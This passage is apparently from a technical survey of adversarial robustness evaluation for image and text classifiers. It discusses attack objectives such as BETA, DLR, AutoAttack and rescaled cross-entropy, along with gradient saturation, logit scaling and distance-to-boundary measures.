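Two adversarially trained ImageNet networks showed no significant gain either. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to the spread of difficulty. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or failed altogether on most images, so a better-directed search might have helped on only the 9 or 10 of medium difficulty. This need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding of high-loss failures in adversarially trained networks. Tariolle and Yger used 50 images, and at an incidence of 1.5–3%, only about one would be such a failure. Their experiment could rule out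 a gain as large as the one on the ordinary ResNet-50, but not one of two or three points.

### Searching each rival class in turn

To avoid the jumps in the margin's gradient, Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong class.

1. For each wrong class j, start a separate perturbation.
2. Use gradients to raise z_j − z_y, the amount by which class j's logit exceeds that of the correct class, and project the perturbation back into the budget after each step.
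3. When the steps run out, compare the final differences and keep the perturbation with the largest one.

Each search has a smooth goal because its rival class stays fixed. Robey and colleagues also prove that the reformulation is exact. If the largest difference over all rival classes and permitted perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no permitted perturbation does. In the three-class example, BETA searches against the second and third classes separately, and either search finds an error.

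The proof assumes that each search finds its true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network can't ensure.

Robey and colleagues ran BETA for 30 steps from a single starting point on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. Its estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than those from AutoAttack, the standard test. For the best model, BETA gave 70.78% and AutoAttack 70.69%. BETA was about five times faster on average.

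These results support searching by rival class more than they support BETA itself. AutoAttack already includes a version of APGD that targets individual wrong classes, and with the same 30 steps, that component alone matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine models. The number of searches also grows with the number of classes, from 9 on CIFAR-10 to 999 on ImageNet, where Robey and colleagues did not test the method. Tariolle and Yger's results suggest that searching a few leading rival classes might be enough on ImageNet.

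### Training against the errors a search finds

Adversarial training runs a search inside every training step, so a poor search goal affects the trained network as well as its evaluation. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the developer should use different objectives, each suited to whether it is maximised or minimised. The attacker should maximise the margin by which a wrong class leads the correct one, and the developer should minimise cross-entropy on the input the attacker finds.

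They expected this to cure robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. A ResNet-18 trained against ten-step PGD peaked at 46.74% robust accuracy under the same attack and ended at 39.90%. A network trained against ten-step BETA peaked at 45.67% and ended at 45.39%. The decline almost disappeared, but the peak was no higher, so a developer who stops training at the peak gains little. Under APGD, the two networks' best results were nearly equal, at 44.36% and 44.32%. BETA also makes training considerably slower. Liu and colleagues report a larger benefit from replacing PGD with SDM during training. Across five training methods, the average error rate fell by 2.03 points on unaltered images and 2.20 points under attack.

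Even with a perfect search, training to minimise the average worst-case loss may not minimise the worst-case error. A loss is called adversarially consistent if, on every distribution of data, a network with nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss also has nearly the lowest possible worst-case error. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) characterises exactly which losses qualify when there are two classes. With two classes, p_y and the margin rank all inputs identically, so the failures described above cannot occur and any inconsistency must have a different cause.

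One counterexample uses two classes, A and B, that are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball. The perturbation budget is as wide as the ball, so an attacker can move any point to any other. The classifier gives each point a score and answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. The lowest possible worst-case error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by giving the same answer everywhere. Suppose instead that the score is +0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else. An attacker can move every B to the centre and every A away from it, so the worst-case error is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Moving the scores closer to zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

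The problem arises at scores near zero, where a tiny change in score can reverse the prediction while barely changing the loss. Frank and Niles-Weed show that this is the only obstacle to adversarial consistency. Let φ(s) be the loss when the score favours the correct class by s. The loss is adversarially consistent if and only if some s makes the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) smaller than φ(0). In other words, when both classes are equally likely, some nonzero score must give a lower average loss than a score of zero.

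Cross-entropy fails this condition, since its value at zero is 0.69 and the average for s = 2 is 1.13. Every other convex loss, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, also fails. The ρ-margin loss passes. It is 1 for every wrong answer, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin grows to a chosen value ρ, and stays at 0 beyond it. Its value at zero is therefore 1, while the average for s = ρ is 1/2. Its flat stretches make it consistent, but they have no gradient, which makes the loss harder to train with.

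Frank and Niles-Weed also prove a rate for the ρ-margin loss, under which a worst-case loss within 0.01 of its minimum, for example, guarantees a worst-case error within 0.01 of its own minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) shows that for every adversarially consistent loss, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess loss. Under mild conditions, the same holds for convex losses, including cross-entropy, if no region is close to an even mixture of the two classes under the best possible attack. If some region is close to an even mixture, the bound for a convex loss depends on the particular data.

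Frank describes the counterexample's data, for which "always A" and "always B" are equally good answers, as fairly atypical. If the data have a smooth enough distribution and the best robust classifier is essentially unique, convex losses are consistent too. This makes cross-entropy a more reasonable choice for training than the counterexample suggests. But the theorems cover only two classes and let the classifier be any function, so they don't establish how well cross-entropy works for a particular network with ten or a thousand classes.

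## Saturation, rescaling and false signs of robustness

Projected gradient descent (PGD) depends on gradients. If a network is very confident, the computer may round them to zero. The attack then makes no progress, even if an adversarial example lies well within the perturbation budget, and the tester counts the image as robust. Researchers call it gradient masking when gradients give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist.

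### The gradient of p_y

The log-odds of the true class, ℓ = ln(p_y / (1 − p_y)), can take any value, but p_y flattens out as it nears 0 or 1. Solving for p_y gives p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−ℓ)). Its derivative with respect to ℓ is

exp(−ℓ) / (1 + exp(−ℓ))² = p_y(1 − p_y),

so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the input is

∇p_y = p_y(1 − p_y)∇ℓ.

Cross-entropy is −ln p_y. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by p_y, which leaves −(1 − p_y)∇ℓ. Ignoring the sign, the two factors compare as follows:

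| p_y | Factor for p_y | Factor for cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A small change in the log-odds changes p_y about 2,500 times less when p_y is 0.9999 than when it is 0.5. Cross-entropy removes this saturation when p_y is near 0 but not when it is near 1, where an attack on a confident, correct prediction starts.

The length of PGD's steps doesn't normally depend on the size of the gradient, so a small positive factor on the gradient causes problems only when the computer rounds.

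### The limits of single precision

Networks commonly run in single precision, a 32-bit number format that keeps about seven significant digits. With two classes and a logit margin m, p_y is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). At a margin of about 17, exp(−m) drops below about 0.00000006, so adding it to 1 changes nothing and the computed p_y is exactly 1.

The rival's probability stays above zero at much larger margins, because single precision can represent very small numbers as long as they are not added to a large one. It becomes zero at a margin between 87 and 103, depending on whether the hardware keeps the smallest numbers or replaces them with zero.

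Between these limits, the computed gradient can point the wrong way. Croce and Hein write the gradient of cross-entropy as (p_y − 1)∇z_y plus a term p_k∇z_k for each wrong class k. When p_y rounds to 1, the correct class's term disappears but the wrong classes' terms remain. Suppose there is one wrong class, and brightening a pixel raises its logit by 1 and the correct class's logit by 2. Brightening strengthens the correct prediction, so the attack should darken the pixel. PGD brightens it instead, because only the wrong class's term is left in the gradient.

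At still larger margins, every term is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some developers use to save time, p_y rounds to 1 at a margin of about 8, and the rival's probability reaches zero at a margin between 10 and 17. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens at margins of about 37 and over 700, respectively.

### Ballot classifiers with zero gradients

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Each image has 40 × 50 pixels and is classed as either blank or marked. One of their data sets contains 35,429 blank bubbles and 7,250 filled ones, with no doubtful cases. They wanted to know whether a dishonest printing firm could add a faint pattern to a blank bubble so that the counting machine would read it as marked.

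Three of Mahmood and colleagues' networks seemed to resist PGD and two related attacks, and kept some accuracy even when the researchers removed the limit on the perturbation. That cannot be real robustness, because an attacker without a limit could replace a blank bubble with a filled one. The researchers traced the attacks' failure to gradients that the software had computed as zero.

They had trained these networks in the ordinary way, without any defence. As far as they know, every earlier case of gradient masking came from an attempt to stop adversarial examples. But ordinary training can also produce large margins. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so on an easy task training can keep widening margins long after every prediction is correct.

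The attacks worked once Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss computed from logits. Printing and scanning removed much of the perturbation, but some attacks could still have changed the result of a close race, where a 5% success rate can be enough. The team attacked common research networks and doesn't claim that any real counting machine uses them.

### The same decisions at a different scale

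Multiplying all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class stays the same for every input. The probabilities and gradients do change. Take the cat picture from the beginning, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck:

| Logits multiplied by | p_y | Cross-entropy | Rise in cross-entropy per unit fall in the original cat logit | Dog's share of the weight |
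|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 1 after rounding | 0 after rounding | 0 after rounding | 100% |

A factor of 10 makes the gradient about 700 times smaller, and a factor of 100 reduces it to zero in single precision. The network is equally easy to fool in all four rows.

The last column shows a separate effect, unrelated to rounding. The cross-entropy gradient equals a sum over the wrong classes, Σ p_k∇(z_k − z_y), so each wrong class is weighted by its probability. With small logits, dog and truck get almost equal weight, but with large logits the attack targets only the wrong class with the highest logit, as an attack on the logit margin would.

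Developers usually express the scale as a temperature T, a positive number that divides all logits before softmax. Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, trains one network at a high temperature T and uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same T. The second network then runs at temperature 1. Because training divided the logits by T, the second network learns to produce logits about T times larger than usual.

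Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. In the distilled network, most wrong-class probabilities rounded to zero, and so did the gradients. In the original tests of the defence on handwritten digits, attack success had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Higher temperatures were disabling the attacks, which made the network seem more robust.

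Carlini and Wagner explain that the oldest of these attacks gets usable gradients once the logits are again divided by T. Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why.

Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had tried to control the position of its decision boundary directly. Without division, almost every gradient entry was zero, and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits alone made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate. On the whole test set, the network's accuracy was 81.30% on clean inputs and still 79.67% under their improved version of PGD when it maximized cross-entropy on the undivided logits. Adding other attacks lowered accuracy to 40.22%.

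### Text classifiers that looked three times as robust

Attacks that never compute a gradient can fail for the same reason. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that swap words or alter characters to fool text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Such an attack typically tries a change and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If no change moves that probability much, it cannot be used to pick out the promising changes.

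Raina and colleagues took a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative and changed only its temperature. They also tested a recent form of adversarial training called DDi, which had made the network extremely confident without anyone intending it. To undo the effect, they searched for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, built adversarial texts at that temperature, and then gave those texts to the original classifier. The table shows accuracy under two attacks, PWWS, which swaps words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters:

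| Classifier | Average confidence | PWWS | PWWS, adjusted | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 20.42% | – | 20.11% | – |
| Logits scaled up | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.90% | 65.60% | 21.06% |
| Logits scaled down | 50.00007% | 25.17% | 20.86% | 32.18% | 21.98% |
| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 61.07% | 22.16% | 66.73% | 22.28% |

The first three classifiers give the same answer to every text, so the differences between them before adjustment don't measure robustness. After adjustment, DDi training was barely more accurate under attack than the ordinary network, though it had seemed to triple accuracy before. It was also behind adversarial training with PGD, which reached 26.70% under PWWS.

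The cause was a step in DDi training that rescales gradients to a standard length. When Raina and colleagues added this step to ordinary training, accuracy under the PWWS attack rose to 53.03%, then fell back to 21.36% once they corrected the temperature. A developer could easily make this mistake, since it can't be detected from clean accuracy.

Scaling the logits down also causes a rounding problem. The scaled-down classifier's average confidence is 0.5000007, and single precision has only about a dozen values between 0.5 and that number. Changing a word can therefore weaken the prediction without visibly changing the probability.

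Testers can also choose the temperature without running an attack, by minimising average cross-entropy on labelled, unaltered texts. This takes less computation and worked about as well on the overconfident networks. It failed on the underconfident network, leaving accuracy at 27.58% under PWWS and 31.52% under DeepWordBug. Raina and colleagues recommend this method as a minimum for every robustness test. An attacker can also build adversarial texts on the ordinary network and try them on the DDi network, but this lowered accuracy less than adjusting the temperature did.

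They also propose training at a high temperature as a real defence. At T = 200, accuracy after temperature correction rose from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by a percentage point. The method resembles defensive distillation without the second network, so it deserves some suspicion. Logit scale is unlikely to explain the gain after the correction, but the evidence comes from four standard attacks, none designed to defeat this defence.

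### Geometry-aware adversarial training

Some defences look weaker when the tester makes the logits larger. Geometry-aware adversarial training gives more weight to training images that PGD can cause the model to misclassify within a few steps, and less to images that stay correctly classified for longer. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD was 53.76%, 7 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training.

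*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with all logits multiplied by factors between 0.01 and 100. The attack on the geometry-aware network was strongest at a factor of 10, where it cut accuracy to 43.89%, below the 46.73% of ordinary adversarial training. Running PGD for 200 steps without rescaling had made little difference, so a tester who relied on longer searches would have missed the problem.

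Multiplying by 10 had the opposite effect on the two comparison networks. Accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61% for ordinary adversarial training, and from 46.79% to 68.63% for a variant that trains on milder attacks. Both were easiest to fool at their normal scale. No single multiplier suits every network, so a tester has to try several.

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplication restored the gradients, citing Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, and multiplying them normally makes saturation worse, as it apparently did for the two comparison networks. A better explanation may be that the geometry-aware network spreads its probability over many classes, so PGD at the normal scale pushes the input toward too many of them at once. Multiplying the logits by 10 would concentrate the attack on the strongest competing class. Where PGD missed errors at the normal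 scale, it would then have produced the high-loss non-adversarial examples described earlier. Hitaj and colleagues did not report the network's logits, which would help to show which explanation is right.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

An attacker can avoid choosing a temperature by searching on something other than cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network choose a particular wrong class t. The attack minimises

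size of the perturbation + c · f,

where f is an objective that should reach zero once the network chooses t, and c sets how much f counts. The table gives average Euclidean distances and success rates on handwritten digits, for the wrong class that was easiest to reach and for the hardest. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Objective f | Easiest class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|
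| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Largest other probability minus p_t, cut off at zero | 4.55 (80%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Smoothed version of the same difference | 4.54 (77%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| 0.5 minus p_t, cut off at zero | 5.01 (86%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of p_t | 1.97 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Largest other logit minus z_t, cut off at zero | 1.94 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Smoothed version of the same difference | 1.96 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

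The three objectives that use probabilities without a logarithm failed often. Their short distances for the hardest class come only from the minority of images on which they succeeded. The formula for the gradient of p_y holds for any class, and it explains the failures. At the original image, p_t is close to 0, so the factor p_t(1 − p_t) makes the gradient tiny and the search needs an enormous c to move. For "0.5 minus p_t", the average c was about a million. Near the decision boundary, the gradient is no longer tiny, and the same c gives the size of the perturbation negligible weight in the search.

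Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst objective and say that the best and worst objectives differ by a factor of three. Their table doesn't support this ranking of cross-entropy, since attacks using it always succeeded, with distances only 27–29% longer than those found with the logit difference. The results are stronger evidence against raw probabilities than against cross-entropy. The printed formula for cross-entropy also appears to have the wrong sign, and the one for the fifth objective takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

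The logit difference gave the shortest or nearly the shortest distances throughout, and Carlini and Wagner built their attacks on it. They added a setting, κ, for attackers who want the classifier to be confident in its error. The search continues until class t leads by κ.

When the attack can aim for any wrong class, the same idea means lowering the logit margin m. This avoids softmax and its saturation, but the margin's gradient still has jumps. Croce and Hein also point out that an extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle hide this gradient too.

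### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that, like the predicted class, stays the same when someone adds a constant to all logits or multiplies them by a positive number. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. An added constant cancels within each difference, and a multiplier cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. For the cat picture, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the ratio is −1/2, and it is still −1/2 after multiplication by 10 or 100. For the altered copy, with logits 1.2, 1.5 and 0, it is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. It is positive only when the prediction is wrong. For a correct prediction it lies between −1 and 0, and raising it brings the runner-up closer to the correct class relative to the class in third place.

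Croce and Hein ran their improved PGD on 43 networks with each loss. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. These tests limited perturbations by the maximum norm, and the choice of loss hardly mattered when the limit was Euclidean.

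The DLR ratio needs at least three classes. With two there is no third logit, and using the second in its place would always give −1 for a correct prediction and +1 for an error, so the gradient would be zero. The same is true of any two-class loss that stays the same when the logits are shifted or rescaled. If adding a constant to both logits leaves the loss unchanged, it can depend only on their difference. If multiplying both by a positive constant also leaves it unchanged, it can depend only on the sign of that difference, which changes only at the decision boundary. Mahmood and colleagues therefore had to modify DLR for their two-class ballots, and they describe the result as a version of Carlini and Wagner's loss. This version avoids softmax but is no longer protected against rescaling.

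Croce and Hein also use a targeted form that pursues one wrong class t:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

The targeted form needs at least four classes. If the denominator were still z_(1) − z_(3), a correct prediction with t in third place would always score −1, and the search would have no gradient. Searches using the targeted form found more errors on 35 of 36 networks for colour images, with gains of up to 12 percentage points, but each target requires a separate search.

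DLR cannot help when the network's logits change discontinuously with the input. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change in the input can switch activations on or off. Gradients are then accurate only over a neighbourhood too small to guide a search for adversarial inputs, whatever the temperature or loss.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

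Since each loss fails on some networks, AutoAttack combines four different attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- FAB, which uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 tries.

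APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and first checks its progress after 22% of the run. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It also adds part of each movement to the next.

The table shows accuracy after each attack on five CIFAR-10 networks, with a maximum-norm budget of about 8/255:

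| Training or defence | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Direct control of the boundary | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Replacement for cross-entropy in training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Regularised gradients | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
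| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On ordinary adversarial training, the three attacks that use gradients (cross-entropy, targeted DLR and FAB) give nearly the same robust accuracy. On the third network, testing with cross-entropy alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89%, when the true figure is zero. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no errors and Square Attack found the most. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks on networks with fixed outputs. It was always less than 12 points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

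Croce and Hein nevertheless kept cross-entropy, partly because other researchers use it widely and partly because it works best on randomised defences. These defences make the network's output partly random, so an image just past the decision boundary may fool it on one run and not on the next. The attacker therefore has to keep lowering p_y well past the first error, which the cross-entropy attack does. It beat DLR in all nine of their tests on these defences. In one test it reduced accuracy to 11.69%, compared with 15.88% for DLR.

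AutoAttack can still miss many errors. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 tries and ten starting points against k-winners-take-all, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks also doesn't adapt to a defence built with those attacks in mind.

### Cross-entropy at an automatic scale

In 2023, Yu and Xu proposed keeping cross-entropy but rescaling the logits at every step. Their loss divides all logits by Δ, the gap between the two largest, so the rescaled gap is always 1. The gradient calculation treats Δ as a constant.

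Holding Δ constant gets around the two-class problem. With two classes, the loss takes only two values, 0.31 for a correct prediction and 1.31 for an error, but the gradient still points towards the rival. A tester could follow that gradient but couldn't use the loss to tell which of two correctly classified images is closer to an error.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace the gap of 1 with a value t* chosen to minimise rounding errors relative to the gradient. While the prediction is still correct, they multiply the logits by the number c that maximises c(1 − p), where p is the top-class probability after rescaling. This product is small if c is very small, or if c is so large that p approaches 1. With two classes, the best gap is about 1.28, which corresponds to a rescaled probability of 0.78.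 The product there is only about 4% higher than at a gap of 1, so the refinement has little room to help. Across 15 CIFAR-10 networks under the maximum norm, it lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with the 2023 version.

The gain over plain cross-entropy is much larger. Each loss in this table had 100 steps, while AutoAttack used at least 4,900:

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
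|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Direct control of the boundary | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Rescaled cross-entropy came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 networks, so it is a good choice for a quick test. Yu and colleagues also claim an advantage over GAMA-PGD, another 100-step attack, on every network, but their own figures contradict this for both ImageNet networks and for two of the three networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

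They attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the network in the third row, whose gradients were almost all zero, but less so for typical adversarially trained networks, which are much less confident. At a p_y of 0.65, 1 − p_y is 0.35, which single precision represents accurately. The new scale also changes which rival classes the attack targets. As the two leading logits approach each other, Δ shrinks, the multiplier grows, and the attack concentrates on the strongest rival just when the input is close to being misclassified. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate these explanations, because it would reduce rounding errors without changing how the attack weights the rival classes.

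The exception among the 15 is the network from MMA training, which aims to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. Its accuracy was 47.05% under rescaled cross-entropy and 39.76% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein also tested a smaller MMA network. Ordinary DLR left it with 50.26% accuracy, almost the same as cross-entropy, but targeted DLR, which searches separately for each rival class, lowered it to 41.74%, within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's result. The separate searches found errors that a better-scaled loss alone probably would have missed, which may also explain the gap on the first network.

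## Distance to the nearest error and local sensitivity

Multiplying all logits by ten can make an attack fail, but it does not change any input's distance to the nearest error. Distance is therefore a more reliable measure than p_y. It is also much harder to compute, because the exact distance depends on how the network classifies every altered image nearby, while p_y requires only one run of the network.

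Fawzi and colleagues define the distance for a two-class classifier with a score f that is positive for one class and negative for the other:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to f(x) · f(x + r) ≤ 0.

The product is negative when x and x + r get different answers. Averaged over the data, Δ(x) gives the robustness measure described earlier.

Fawzi and colleagues give an example with square images that each contain one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and darker by a in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can therefore get every image right by adding up all the pixels, without detecting the direction of the line. For images of 28 × 28 pixels with a = 0.01, turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a change with a Euclidean length of about 7.4, but the smallest change that makes this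 classifier mislabel an image has a length of 0.28. They prove that no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average distance to the nearest error on these images.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

As with robust accuracy, attacks give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, and proofs give a lower bound. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.5 and a proof rules out errors within 0.2, the nearest error is between 0.2 and 0.5 away.

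Minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, search for this distance directly. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that the distance found for an image can vary with the attack and its settings. They therefore run several attacks and keep the shortest distance for each image, though an attack they did not include could still find a closer error. Under the Euclidean norm, with a limit of 4,000 passes through the network, their combination estimated robustness at least as tightly as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks. The distances also give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, because no perturbation within a budget ε can cause an error on an image exactly when its nearest error is more than ε away.

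### The margin divided by its gradient

A much cheaper estimate needs only the logits and their gradients at the original input. Let g be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of one rival class. For a small perturbation δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ.

The prediction changes when g reaches zero, so the question is how fast a perturbation of a given size can bring g down. Under the maximum norm, the best perturbation of size r moves every pixel by r against the sign of its gradient, which lowers g by r times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Under the Euclidean norm, the best perturbation points straight against the gradient and lowers g by r times the gradient's Euclidean length. Mathematicians call the quantity that multiplies r the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇g‖* here. Setting r · ‖∇g(x)‖* equal to g(x) gives

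estimated distance = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖*.

With more than two classes, the tester divides the logit gap for each rival class by the length of that gap's gradient and takes the smallest result. The nearest rival may not be the class with the second-highest logit. If the runner-up trails by 1 and the gradient has length 2, the distance is 0.5. A class that trails by 3 is only 0.3 away if its gradient has length 10.

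For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the estimate is exact. In the example with the lines, g is 0.28 and the gradient has a Euclidean length of 1, so the Euclidean distance is 0.28. The absolute values of the gradient add up to 28, so the maximum-norm distance is 0.01, and darkening every pixel by 0.01 removes the difference in brightness that the classifier relies on. The formula leaves out the limits on pixel values, which can make the true distance longer. Rescaling the logits multiplies g and its gradient by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change.

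Most networks are not linear, and the slope at the input may be very different from the slope on the way to the boundary. The table shows four ways in which a gap can shrink as the input moves a distance t in the worst direction:

| Gap at distance t | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − 0.1t − t² | 10 | 0.95 |
| exp(−5t) − 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| p_y − 1/2, where the log-odds are 10 − t | 11,000 | 10 |

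In the second row, the function is nearly flat at the input and then bends down, so the estimate is ten times too long. In the third, it starts steep and levels off, so the estimate is too short. In the last row, the estimate for a two-class linear classifier uses the probability instead of the logits, which would have given a distance of exactly 10. The probability has saturated, so its gradient is tiny and the boundary seems 1,100 times farther away than it is.

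A guarantee requires the local Lipschitz constant L, which is the steepest slope, or largest value of ‖∇g‖*, within a distance R of the input. Within that region, g cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance, so the nearest error is at least g(x)/L or R away, whichever is smaller. For the second row with R = 1, the steepest slope is 2.1 and the guaranteed distance is 0.48, about half the true distance. With R = 5, the steepest slope is 10.1 and the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.10. Too large a region weakens the guarantee by including steep slopes that are unrelated to the nearest error.

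### Jacobian norms

Some researchers measure sensitivity by the size of the gradient alone, without the margin. The Jacobian is the table of all derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input value. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) computed this norm for the softmax probabilities of thousands of networks on four image datasets, averaging it over test images. Computing the norm requires no labels. Its square, multiplied by the variance of small random noise added to the input, approximates the expected squared change in the probabilities. The norm therefore describes the effect of an average perturbation, not the worst one, which an attacker looks for.

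Nearly all the networks in the main comparison classified every training image correctly, but their accuracy on test images varied widely. Those with a smaller average norm tended to lose less accuracy between training and test. Training on random labels raised the norm, and adding shifted copies of the training images lowered it. Novak and colleagues tested only fully connected networks. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the finding to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and reports that sensitivity to random perturbations predicts test loss even when measured before training.

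For single images the results were less tidy. The images with the very largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than correctly classified ones. With two classes, a short calculation shows why. The norm is

√2 · p_y(1 − p_y) · ‖∇ℓ‖,

where ℓ is again the log-odds of the true class. The factor p_y(1 − p_y), familiar from the gradient of p_y, is tiny at both extremes, so a confident error looks as stable as a confident correct answer.

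The formula also shows that an input with a small Jacobian norm can still be close to the boundary. Suppose one input has log-odds of 10 that fall by 1,000 per unit of distance, and another has log-odds of 0.5 that fall by 1 per unit. If the slopes are constant, the first input is 0.01 from the boundary and the second is 0.5 away. Their Jacobian norms are 0.06 and 0.33, so the input that is 50 times closer to the boundary has the smaller norm.

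The norm of the logits' Jacobian avoids saturation, but Novak and colleagues found that it predicted test performance less well. The norm also counts changes that cannot affect the predicted class. If a perturbation raises every logit by 1, for example, the norm reflects a large change even though the margin stays the same.

*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) compared two local measures with the damage done by attacks on neural operators, which are networks that predict physical quantities such as a temperature field. The first measure was the largest change in the output that a small perturbation could cause. The second counted only change that increased the existing error, and it tracked the damage more closely, especially at small perturbation budgets. For a classifier, the equivalent of the second measure would be the gradient of the margin,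 not the norm of the whole Jacobian.

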